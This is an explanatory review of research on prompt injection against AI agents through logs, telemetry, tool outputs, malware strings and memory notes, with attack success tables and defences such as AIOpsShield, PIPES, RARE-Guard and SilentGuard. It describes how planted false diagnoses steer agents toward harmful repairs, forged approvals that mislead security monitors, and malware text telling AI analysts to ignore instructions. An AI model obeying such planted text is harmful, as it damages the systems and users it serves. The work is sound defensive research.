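*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025; USENIX Security 2026) examines what an outsider could do to such an agent using only a system's public interface. The attacks mainly used error messages. Systems often record the input that led to an error, such as the address of a missing page or the name of a nonexistent user, so that developers can find the cause.

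The researchers' automated tool tried every input it could find, so it worked without advance information about which inputs the system recorded. On a social network application, 120 requests left the tool's text in 29 telemetry records. One request can leave the same text in several records, which an agent might mistake for independent confirmation. Errors caused by the requests can also trigger the alert that starts the agent.

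The planted text gave a plausible but false cause for the errors and recommended fixing them by installing software from a source the attacker controlled, returning to a version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting.

This worked because the agents' job was to find a cause and a repair, and the text supplied both. The false cause also matched the errors under investigation, because the attacker had produced them. The agents usually overlooked that an error message has no good reason to contain repair advice. They often added correct details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the web server. Those details could make the false diagnosis more convincing to a human reviewer.

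### Success rates by agent and model

Pasquini and colleagues tested two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, with two models each. Flash adds supervision of the workflow and can take past failures into account. They attacked each combination of design and model 15 times, five times for each of the three harmful repairs. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| Application | ReAct, GPT-4o | ReAct, GPT-4.1 | Flash, GPT-4o | Flash, GPT-4.1 |
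|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | 15 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| Online shop | 15 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Hotel booking | 13 | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| Total out of 45 | 43 | 39 | 43 | 37 |

Of the 180 attacks, 162 (90%) succeeded. The success rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1, while the two agent designs differed by only about two percentage points. The hotel application was the hardest to attack because outsiders could influence only its record of requested web addresses. The encoding used there garbled the planted text, and the agent sometimes ignored that text.

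The applications had no real fault, so the agent never had to weigh the false diagnosis against evidence of a real one. An attack counted as a success if the agent proposed the harmful repair, though a careful engineer might still have rejected it. Another language model judged whether the proposed repair matched the attacker's, although the researchers checked 20 of its decisions by hand and found no mistakes.

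When Flash with GPT-4.1 inspected the system on a schedule rather than in response to an alert, 11 of 15 attacks still succeeded.

### Why prompt-injection filters miss false diagnoses

Pasquini and colleagues tested whether the false diagnosis mattered by replacing it with ten stock prompt-injection phrases, each followed by the harmful repair. They used the social network application with ReAct and GPT-4o, where all 15 of the original attacks had succeeded. None of the stock phrases worked. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 53.6% of runs and ignored it in 42.9%.

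Filters designed to detect prompt injection missed most or all of the false diagnoses. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 detected none, and DataSentinel, a research system, detected 15%. None of the three flagged any harmless text. Unlike the attacks these filters look for, the planted diagnoses resembled ordinary technical advice and did not tell the agent to abandon its task.

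Filters can also miss commands in tool output. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted commands in realistic cloud logs and error reports. Microsoft's filter detected 1 of 32 and Google's detected none, although both recognised the same commands without the surrounding log text.

A stricter detector setting may catch more attacks but also block normal work. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that detectors at their default settings raised false alarms on a fifth of harmless tool outputs. One detector gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password change. With false alarms limited to 1%, the detectors missed almost every injected output.

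### Tests on newer models

Pasquini and colleagues ran their agents only on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which date from 2024 and 2025. In April 2026, Shah tested eight models, some of them newer. Shah's agents could investigate problems and try to fix them, but the test harness intercepted their commands. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of trials in which the model tried to run a dangerous command.

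| Model | The planted command | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 99.4 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 88.1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 62.5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tried the planted command, but it tried other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials with the planted text and in none with harmless logs. The planted text may therefore have influenced its investigation. Claude Opus 4.6 tried dangerous commands about as often with harmless logs, so its results don't suggest the same influence. These comparisons are rough because the harmless logs described different problems and each model had only 50 trials with them.

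Telling the agents to investigate without making repairs reduced use of the planted command to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still tried it in 30% of trials. Shah also recommends giving a debugging agent only read-only tools. This prevents the agent from running a harmful repair itself, but someone with the access to run one could still act on its false diagnosis.

Shah's results provide little evidence about how models handle false claims that contain no command. A model may refuse to run a command it finds in a log and still believe a false claim there.

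A similar attack works on coding agents that read error reports. In June 2026, Tenet Security showed that outsiders could use a public credential to send fake reports to Sentry, an error-tracking service. When a developer asked an agent to fix the reported error, the agent ran the attacker's code on the developer's machine. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, this happened even when the agents had instructions to ignore such text. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that the planted commands were impossible to distinguish from Sentry's own repair guidance.

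### When the outsider's text is the evidence

An agent investigating an attack has a harder problem because it may need to read what the attacker wrote. A log of an attempted break-in often contains the malicious request, and the attacker can include a misleading message in it.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested whether text planted in malicious log entries could make GPT-4o-mini label them harmless, using 120 entries in each condition. Direct commands to label an entry harmless never worked. When the planted text falsely claimed that an administrator had approved the entry, the model labelled 68% of the entries harmless. That fell to 15% when the researchers marked where each field began and ended and told the model not to treat field values as instructions.

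Summaries were more vulnerable than labels. Text that imitated the log's structure and included a forged verdict misled the model in 96% of summaries. These summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary, but did not explicitly label the entry as benign, so a monitor that checked only for that label would have missed nearly all of them.

The strongest defence reduced the average success rate of attacks from 26.6% to 11.8% across all tasks and attack types. It limited the model to a fixed set of answers, which prevents misleading wording, but the model can still choose the wrong answer. The study used artificial logs and one small, older model, so its percentages may not apply to current security agents.

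### Removing the text that outsiders control

Pasquini and colleagues propose AIOpsShield, a defence that removes outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent reads it. Before deployment, it sends a harmless marker through every input it can find, then searches the telemetry for it to learn where outsiders can write. A language model then creates a pattern for each affected kind of log message, while ordinary code handles records with a fixed structure.

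When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces each value that outsiders control with a placeholder such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still tell that two failed logins used the same name. Human operators can still see the original records.

None of the attacks succeeded when the researchers repeated them with AIOpsShield in place. To test whether AIOpsShield hurt performance when there was no attack, they ran Flash with GPT-4.1 three times on each of 12 tasks. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it.

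This is limited evidence that the removed text does not matter. The agent failed five of the tasks in every run with or without AIOpsShield, so those tasks could not show whether removing text hurt its performance. The 12 tasks also covered only two kinds of fault, a wrongly configured port and a missing database user. If an unusual character in a customer's name crashed a program, the placeholder would hide the cause, because the cleaned log shows whether two names differ but not whether either contains that character.

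The same loss makes AIOpsShield poorly suited to many security investigations. An agent cannot recognise a malicious web request once the defence replaces it with a placeholder. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on security agents too, but they designed their defence on the assumption that text from outsiders contributes little to the diagnosis.

AIOpsShield can also miss a field if the initial search does not reach it, or if a message has too little structure for a reliable pattern. The researchers recommend checking the patterns by hand. A software update may add new messages, so the operator would need to repeat the search. The defence does not cover other sources, such as a malicious tool, or stop an outsider from distorting an error count by causing many errors.

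### Limiting what each field may claim

Kariyappa and colleagues developed PIPES at NVIDIA and published it in August 2026. It lets the agent keep outsiders' text when that text stays within its permitted role. Each field has a contract stating who controls it and what it may describe. For example, a merchant's tag may describe that merchant's product, but it may not set a platform rating or describe another merchant.

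Ordinary code checks numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, and PIPES then treats these as trusted. A language model checks free text in two ways:

- The prior check asks whether the field contains the kind of information its contract allows.
- The provenance check asks whether the field contradicts a more trusted source.

The tag that gives a platform rating of 4.9 fails both checks, because tags may not give platform ratings and the platform's own figure is 3.9. A tag is not a violation just because it comes from a less trusted source, so an ordinary one such as "rice noodles" passes.

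Emails and web pages can contain almost anything, so a fixed contract would be too broad to help. PIPES instead checks them against the agent's reason for opening them. If the agent is looking for a verification code from GitHub, PIPES checks that the email contains a code and that the email application has authenticated GitHub as the sender. An email in which someone else claims to control the agent's next step would fail.

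In the experiments, PIPES removed every field that failed a check. For emails and web pages, it removed the whole message or the section written by one source. A company could instead warn the agent, block the whole response or ask a person.

### The six benchmark splits

Each attack changed one part of one tool response. If *o*<sub>t</sub> is the original response, *f* the field an outsider controls and *p* the planted text, the agent receives

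*õ*<sub>t</sub> = *o*<sub>t</sub>[*f* ← *p*]

with everything else unchanged. A language model wrote the planted text and had up to ten attempts. After each failure, it saw the agent's reasoning and the defence's reasons for intervening, which a real outsider would rarely see.

Kariyappa and colleagues used three splits from VitaBench (delivery, in-store services and travel booking) and three from AgentDyn (shopping, GitHub and daily life). The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against an agent running Gemma 4 31B. The action guard reviews each proposed action, and DRIFT uses a plan of permitted actions and removes injected text.

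| Split | Attacks | No defence | Action guard | DRIFT | PIPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 69 | 84.1 | 29.0 | 26.1 | 1.4 |
| In-store services | 38 | 94.7 | 36.8 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| Travel booking | 28 | 89.3 | 50.0 | 14.3 | 7.1 |
| Shopping | 20 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GitHub | 20 | 85.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Daily life | 20 | 95.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |

PIPES reduced the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 2.3%, and 4 of the 195 attacks succeeded against it. When there was no attack, average task performance was 92.5% with PIPES and 90.6% without it. This rise may be due to chance, since one task changes the score on an AgentDyn split by five points.

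The action guard stopped nearly all the attacks on AgentDyn but let through between 29% and 50% of those on VitaBench. This is probably because the VitaBench attacks tried to make small changes to what the user had requested, such as a different quantity or address, which are harder to recognise as wrong from the action alone. The guard also lowered task performance from 95% to 70% on both the shopping and GitHub splits.

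GPT-5.6 Luna was more resistant than Gemma, but without a defence, attacks still succeeded in 33% to 39% of cases on the VitaBench splits. Across all six splits, PIPES reduced average attack success from 21.6% to 1.1%, while task performance rose from 84.0% to 86.5%. Pasquini and colleagues, Shah, and Pandey and Bhujang tested no model newer than these two.

### What PIPES leaves open

Most of the attacks succeeded against the same Gemma model that did the screening. The model did much better as a screener because it had a contract and a narrower question. In terms of the data processing inequality, the contract supplies information that the tool response lacks.

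Someone has to write that contract for each tool. The researchers wrote theirs using documentation, the structure of the responses and up to ten harmless examples of each field. They expect that tool developers will publish contracts, but existing tools may not have them. A contract would let false claims through if it gave a merchant too much authority, and would remove useful information if it were too narrow.

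The screening model can also make mistakes, and it has to read the attacker's text to judge it. Gemma also wrote the attacks, so the results do not show how PIPES would handle attacks written by a stronger model. Each attack controlled only one field, and testing attacks that coordinate several fields was left for future work.

PIPES does not check whether a permitted claim is true. If Attacker Noodles labels its own very spicy dish "mild", the label may not contradict anything else in the response. PIPES would probably let it through, and a user who asked for mild noodles could get the wrong meal. The agent would need another source, such as customer reviews, to discover the error.

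### Testing an agent for this weakness

A builder can adapt the first step of AIOpsShield by putting a harmless marker into each input that outsiders control and searching the agent's tool results for it. The fields where the marker appears are the ones to test. The builder can then use fault injection in a test environment, planting a false claim in one field at a time.

The false claim used in a test should fit the task, because an agent that ignores a crude command may still accept a plausible explanation. The test needs repeated runs, since an attack that fails once may work later. After adding a defence, the builder also needs to run the agent without an attack, including on some tasks that depend on outsiders' text. Otherwise, the builder could miss that the defence removes useful evidence.

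## Tracking where each observation came from

PIPES screens each field of a tool response before the agent reads it. But an agent usually bases its conclusion on many observations. Some pass through several tools before reaching the agent, and others come back days later in its own notes. To weigh them together, the agent needs a record of each observation's provenance (its origin and history).

Santos-Grueiro studied this problem in agents that analyse compiled programs written by an adversary, who controls much of what the agent reads. The tools in the study extract everything correctly, but the agent errs when it treats an observation as an instruction, proof or an established fact without good reason.

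### Five questions about one string

Suppose a string extractor finds the text "credential_dump_enabled" in a program, which suggests that the program copies stored passwords. Santos-Grueiro keeps five properties of an observation apart:

| Property | Question | Answer for this string |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction integrity | Did the tool extract it correctly? | Yes |
| Record origin | Which tool made the record? | The string extractor |
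| Payload origin | Who controls the content? | Whoever wrote the program |
| Instruction privilege | May it direct the agent's actions? | No |
| Evidential weight | Which claims can it support? | Only that the text is in the file |

A single label such as "trusted" would hide these differences, because a reliable extractor found unreliable text. The answers also vary between records. For example, a trusted tool's log of a running program can support claims about what the program did, but the agent must not follow instructions in the log's text.

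### How agents misuse correct observations

Santos-Grueiro describes three failures. One is authority confusion, in which the agent treats text from the program as guidance from its user. The example is a note inside a program that says the program is a harmless configuration parser and that the network checks should be skipped. An agent can safely quote this note in its report, but if it skips the checks because of the note, the attacker has steered the investigation.

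Evidence confusion occurs when an agent uses weak or repeated observations to confirm a serious claim. It might report that a program steals passwords because several tools displayed the string "credential_dump_enabled", although no tool found code that steals anything.

Tainted-state promotion happens when an agent reuses an unconfirmed note as an established fact. For example, a note from an earlier session might name a malware family and add "remote control confirmed", although nobody had confirmed it, and a later report might then repeat the claim without new evidence. Neither this failure nor evidence confusion requires the attacker to write a command.

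### Malware that addresses AI analysts

Malware authors have already tried to influence AI analysts. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a Windows malware prototype containing a message that tells language models to ignore their instructions and report that they found no malware. The message failed against both models the firm tried, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt in Mac spyware, which the firm links to North Korea with high confidence. The spyware contains 38 fake system messages, formatted to imitate the way a harness passes data to a model. The messages warn of problems such as expired tokens and a full disk, to make an agent abandon its analysis. SentinelLABS does not report testing whether this works.

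In June 2026, the security firm Socket reported a similar trick in Hades, malware that, according to SC Media, steals passwords and keys from developers' machines. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes Socket's explanation that the embedded text never runs and conventional checks still work, but the text could make a poorly designed AI scanner refuse the file or classify it too early.

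Such text is hard to filter out. Crawford and McClure's *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026) tested filters on programs with planted instructions. According to Santos-Grueiro's summary, the filters caught all 20 attacks in lists of strings but only 15 of 24 affected functions in decompiled code. Attacks adapted to evade a trained classifier succeeded in 13 of 20 cases.

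### One string counted three times

An agent can get the string "credential_dump_enabled" from several tools. The string extractor lists it, the decompiler shows it as a constant in the code, and a workflow tool copies it into a field named "capability_hint". All three records come from one place in the program, so treating them as independent evidence is false corroboration.

An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 10% of the programs an agent examines steal passwords, and that this string is three times as likely to appear in a program that does. Before the agent sees the string, the odds that the program steals passwords are 1 to 9. Seeing the string multiplies the odds by three:

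(1/9) × 3 = 3/9, a probability of 25%

If the agent counts the three records as independent, it multiplies by three each time:

(1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/9, a probability of 75%

The agent has become much more confident without learning anything new. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of the same mistake, in which a man who doubts a newspaper story buys another copy of the paper to check it.

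Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales tested whether language models make this mistake with news reports in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026). They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, supported by either one report or three identical copies under the names of different outlets. Another version added a note explaining that the copies were reprints of one story and counted as one source. The table gives the percentage of false claims each model accepted.

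| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 |

The copies had a large effect on the two small models, and the note made no significant difference to either. Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant, and with the note it rejected or declined to judge every claim. Outlet names also mattered. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Different tool names might also make copies look independent, but this experiment did not test that.

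A stronger model can identify that two sources overlap and still count both as independent evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 summaries of medical papers, some of which reported on the same clinical trial. For each of three medical claims, the model picked out the paper from a different trial in all ten attempts. But in a separate task that involved weighing the evidence, it marked a second paper from the same trial as independent support in all five attempts.

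For each of two further claims, telling GPT-5.5 to combine evidence by trial reduced this error from four of five attempts to none. The model still gave credit to trials that were separate. Results for four smaller models were mixed, and many of their answers were in an invalid format, so the instruction may not work as well with other models.

### Keeping the count outside the model

RARE-Guard, Santos-Grueiro's set of controls, uses ordinary code to give every observation an identifier and record where it came from in a separate table, instead of relying on the model to remember which records overlap. The model cites observations by their identifiers but cannot change the table, so a claim of independence written inside a malicious program cannot make the program's text count as an independent source.

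RARE-Guard applies four controls in order. The first, Tool Authorization, checks each action the model proposes against the permissions the analyst has granted. Text from the program may lead the model to suggest a permitted check, but it cannot authorise any action. The control blocks requests such as connecting to a network address the attacker chose.

Next, the Support Gate asks whether the cited observations are the right kind of evidence for the claim. It uses a ladder of evidence:

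| What the agent has found | What it may report |
|---|---|
| The text is in the program | An observation |
| Code refers to the text, or the program can reach that code | Possibly a hypothesis |
| Suitable evidence from the code's structure or from watching it run | A validated finding |

The evidence needed to validate a finding depends on the claim. To report that a program can steal passwords, an agent may need to find code that does so and show that the program can reach it. Code that does something else, such as printing a string on the screen, doesn't support the claim even if the program can reach it. An agent that reads the code through a decompiler also has to allow for the decompiler's errors. The agent may need a trusted record of the theft to report that the program did steal passwords.

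The third control, the Provenance Gate, groups the cited records by source and reapplies the support rule. Records of the same place in the program, or of the same event during a run, count as one. The gate can also trace records back through earlier processing steps and group those with a common ancestor. The three records of "credential_dump_enabled" would therefore count as one.

This grouping depends on recorded history, not on how similar the records look. In the news study, software that compared wording linked 92% of lightly edited copies to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that each of three language models had reworded. Decompiled code and summaries also reword their sources, so comparing text could easily miss that they share one. Two identical strings can also come from different places in a program.

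Finally, the State Gate stores each claim with its status, its supporting records and a mark showing that it came from untrusted material. When the agent retrieves a hypothesis later, it is still labeled a hypothesis, and the agent needs new evidence to upgrade it.

The controls work only if the system assigns the identifiers before it converts the tool results to plain text for the model. Once a harness has merged several results into one block, a later check cannot reliably identify which passages came from the same source.

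### Testing the controls

To test these controls, Santos-Grueiro built RARE-Bench, a collection of small Linux programs, each in several versions. The clean and adversarial versions of a program pass the same recorded behaviour checks, but the adversarial one contains misleading material. Other versions contain harmless extra material or real evidence for a claim, so the tests can also show whether a control rejects true findings.

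A broad first study made 11,520 calls to four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without protection, the models accepted the attacker's false claim or instruction in 7.9% of the 480 adversarial cases with a suitable target. With a combination of instructions, labels and filters, the rate was 5.8%. Santos-Grueiro treats this study as exploratory, partly because the combination changed several things at once.

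The main test of the controls used 20 new programs with each of two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. When the harness mixed text from the program with the model's other input, the models proposed the attacker's unsafe action in 35 of 40 adversarial cases and none of 40 clean ones. The adversarial rate is far higher than in the broad study, which used different programs and covered all three failures, so neither figure estimates how often real attacks would succeed.

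Marking the program's text as data and keeping it separate from the analyst's instructions reduced unsafe proposals from 35 to 15. Tool Authorization then blocked all 15. It allowed the same kind of action in all 40 cases where the analyst had requested it, but the models succeeded at only 8 of those tasks.

Santos-Grueiro tested grouping by applying the gates to identical draft reports, so differences in the models' wording could not affect the comparison. A second test used 16 more programs, and each draft combined the output of three analysis tools, Ghidra, r2pipe and angr. The table shows how many claims each method accepted as validated.

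| Claims | Support Gate only | With grouping by source |
|---|---|---|
| False, main test | 23 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| True, main test | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| False, three tools | 32 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| True, three tools | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

In half of the false cases with three tools, all the records came from one location. In the other half, they came from different locations but shared an earlier source. Grouping records by location alone didn't change the results for the second half, so the system also had to trace each record's earlier processing steps.

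The fall to zero is partly due to how Santos-Grueiro built the test. The false claims depended on overlapping records, and the table correctly listed every overlap. When Santos-Grueiro altered the table to give each record its own source, grouping changed none of 384 decisions. The results show that grouping works when the table is complete, but not how often a builder could produce such a table for real malware.

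With three tools, the Support Gate also validated the false claim in 6 of 32 clean cases and 4 of 32 cases with harmless extra material. Grouping corrected none of these errors.

Using only one tool avoided the false corroboration but could miss true findings. In a smaller test with 16 cases per tool, no draft based on a single tool led to a validated false claim. For true claims, Ghidra alone provided enough support in all 16 cases, but r2pipe did so in only 9 and angr in 5. A builder can therefore keep the extra tools as long as the system records which results overlap.

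The final report also needs protection from false claims. In all 32 false cases with three tools, the model repeated the false claim in a free-text answer that the gates did not check. When Santos-Grueiro instead had ordinary code write the report from only the checked claims, every report matched the gates' decisions.

The programs were all synthetic and harmless, and the main tests used only two models and short, fixed tasks. The three-tool study also barely tested some controls. In all 32 sessions with tool use, the models received the attacker's instruction but never proposed the unsafe action, so those sessions did not test whether Tool Authorization would have stopped it.

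### Sources that overlap in ways nobody recorded

Grouping removes known overlaps, but the remaining sources may still depend on each other. For example, two reports might repeat a third that the system has never seen. Agents can also share less obvious causes of error. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents may provide much less than three agents' worth of independent information if they use the same model family, document collection or upstream tool.

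*Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a stricter system that grades each claim by the chain of sources behind it. The system does not raise a claim's grade when the supporting sources share an upstream source or a model family. This rule correctly blocked upgrades in the controls designed to test it, but it works only if the system has information showing that the sources overlap.

Counting each source only once can discard useful evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much evidence repeated reports from one source provide. In its model, each report is right 65% of the time, and a correlation δ measures how far reports from the same source tend to be right or wrong together. The reports are exact copies when δ = 1, while at δ = 0 their errors are independent despite the shared source label.

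If three agreeing reports count as *w* independent reports, they multiply the odds of a claim by (0.65/0.35)<sup>w</sup>. The table gives *w* from the study and the resulting probability for a claim that starts at 50%.

| δ | *w* | Probability after three agreeing reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

Counting the source once gives 65% in every row, so this rule is correct only for exact copies. Shao and colleagues also instructed language models to follow it. At δ = 0, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost exactly in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. A model's compliance with a provenance rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule improves its conclusions.

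Whether two observations count as separate depends on the question the agent is trying to answer. Suppose two OCR systems read the same total on an invoice. Their errors are partly independent, so their agreement makes a misreading less likely. But the second reading adds no evidence that the supplier charged the right amount, because both readings come from the same invoice. A table of sources should therefore record both the tool and the original document for each observation, so the agent can group observations differently for each question.

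A second tool can confirm that the string "credential_dump_enabled" is in the program. It adds no evidence that the program steals passwords unless it finds something new, such as code that reads the password store.

### Old notes that become facts

Santos-Grueiro tested storage in 16 cases where the agent wrote down a hypothesis and later retrieved it. In eight of them, the model tried to save the hypothesis as validated, and the earlier checks downgraded it. The State Gate preserved the correct status in all 16. But the models never tried to upgrade a stored hypothesis without new evidence, even when the system removed its status, so the experiment could not show whether the gate would block such an upgrade.

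Other memory systems do record uncertain remarks as facts. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that condense conversations into notes for later use. Kwon planted tentative claims that a user called Alice had become an administrator, and both products rewrote every one as a plain statement. A store that kept the original wording preserved the uncertainty. Compaction can also lose such qualifications, but these products are meant to produce lasting facts.

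The wording of agents' notes strongly affected what they did next. In Kwon's test, an agent decided whether to grant requests from Alice, who had permission only to view files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted 81% of requests when its notes described her as an administrator, and none when they described her as "probably" an administrator. Adding to the unqualified note that the claim came from a user did not reduce the rate.

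This can happen without an attacker. In one case, Alice really had been an administrator but had lost that access in a session the memory never recorded. Agents using mem0 wrongly granted 69% of requests, and those using LangMem wrongly granted 75%. A complete record of the original remark would not have revealed the change, although its date might have prompted a check. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, recommends keeping a note's origin, later changes and period of validity together.

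Labelling notes as unverified did not reliably fix the problem. When mem0 stored planted claims, the label reduced wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. A stronger instruction not to trust the notes stopped the wrong grants in the access test, but the agents then referred every request to a person, even when the notes were correct.

Agents did better when they could also look up Alice's permissions in a staff directory. The three models that Kwon tested made the right decision every time, without referring any requests. The directory was always accurate in this experiment, but if someone had updated it from the same mistaken remark, it would have agreed with the agent's notes without independently confirming them.

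## Deciding when the agent should recheck or decline

Yang and colleagues found that an agent can notice that a tool result is doubtful and still use it. A warning or a record of where the result came from therefore helps only if it changes what the agent does next.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested what it takes to change an agent's answer. In their main experiment, agents queried a catalogue of 400 records through an API (an interface that lets programs request data) and had to report how many records met two or three conditions, such as being a tumour sample and having passed quality control. In some runs, the API had a silent fault that affected every request, such as ignoring one of the conditions.

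The table gives average percentages for seven open-weight models. The last column covers runs without a fault.

| What the harness did | Wrong | Correct | No count given | Correct, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 84.9 |
| Attached a warning | 70.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 86.3 |
| Attached a warning and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 5.0 | 76.8 | 83.5 |
| Withheld the suspect value (SilentGuard) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 95.8 | 84.9 |

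The agents noticed the warnings. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. They seem to have assumed they had to give a number, because a short prompt allowing them to decline made a large difference. Without a warning, the same prompt had almost no effect, and 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

### How SilentGuard detects a fault

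A wrong count looks like any other number, so SilentGuard sends the API extra queries whose answers must fit together. If *N* is the number of records returned and *A* and *B* are conditions, a working API satisfies

*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*)

Suppose the catalogue has 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control and 30 failed. When queried for passed, failed and all samples, a working API returns 90, 30 and 120, and the first two counts add up to the third. An API that ignores the quality condition returns 120 for all three queries, so the first two add up to 240 instead of 120. SilentGuard repeats the test for each condition in the request.

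If a count fails the check twice, the harness removes it from the response and accepts only an answer that has passed. Removing the count matters. When the harness left failed counts visible but still accepted only counts that had passed, 8.8% of answers were wrong, often because agents tried other queries until one passed and then reported its count.

A language model acting as judge could not replace the extra queries. The harness blocked every result the judge rejected, yet 70.8% of answers were wrong when the judge was given only the request and response. The error rate fell to 6.1% when the judge was also given the results of the extra queries.

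Of 15 public research APIs, 11 had at least one fault like these. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225 when a request misnamed a filter.

### Differences between models

With a warning and permission to decline, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% across the seven open models. With SilentGuard, it was below 4% for all of them. Three OpenAI models also varied widely in how they responded to warnings:

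| Model | No guard | Warning | Warning and permission | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4 | 11.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3 | 53.9 | 35.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0 | 63.2 | 45.1 | 1.4 |

Telling these three models to run the check themselves cut wrong answers to an average of 4.5%. But their accuracy when there was no fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because they declined most tasks. A builder who relies on a warning therefore needs to retest it after changing models, while a harness that withholds the value depends much less on the model.

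### What withholding cannot do

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by giving no answer. When faults occurred, it also reduced correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%. Dip and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of requests had a fault, an agent with SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with 90% and 24.6% for an unguarded agent.

The agent can sometimes recover if the harness reports what was wrong with the request. On nine real APIs, with one filter misnamed in the documentation, SilentGuard raised the share of correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. The improvement came from checking each request against the API's published list of parameters, which revealed the wrong name and let the agent rewrite the query. When the name was right but the date format was wrong, SilentGuard reduced the share of wrong answers from 97.1% to 20.0%, but the share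 of correct answers was only 2.9%.

The researchers also tried having the harness calculate a replacement count using a different method. On the faults they had designed it for, 57.3% of answers were correct. On six new kinds of fault, it returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, and marked 49 of the wrong ones as verified.

The count check also misses faults that keep the sums consistent, and only an independent source could expose these. When an API was built to give matching false answers, the check caught at most 2.8% of its false counts.

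A check can also block correct work. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four checks that an airline agent's booking changes had to pass. The booking tools accepted changes that broke the airline's rules, and 78% of the agent's failures left a wrong booking record without any tool error. The checks raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from a check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked one. Another check was right only 5% of the time, so builders need to audit each check separately.

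### Whether agents know when to stop

Counting only wrong answers would reward an agent that always declines. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and either decline the other or ask for clarification. The two tasks differ in one detail, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or a conflicting record. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero.

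The July 2026 study tested 17 models. Scores ranged from 33.0% for GPT-4o to 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an average of 45.7%. The models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done, but declined only 59.1% of those they should have declined. By category, average scores were lowest for conflicting evidence (28%) and highest for missing tools (67%).

In some tasks, the reason to decline appeared only in a tool result. In 74% of the cases where agents failed to decline these tasks, they had already seen the reason. In another 23%, they failed because they never found it. A warning or a stricter prompt may help with the first problem, but the second calls for more investigation.

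Prompts can also make agents too cautious. A strict instruction to check the request and decline if anything was wrong raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 40.1% to 62.9% but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 59.1% to 51.2%. Opus's score fell because it completed only 56.4% of the tasks it should have done, down from 76.1%.

### When a check covers less than the agent thinks

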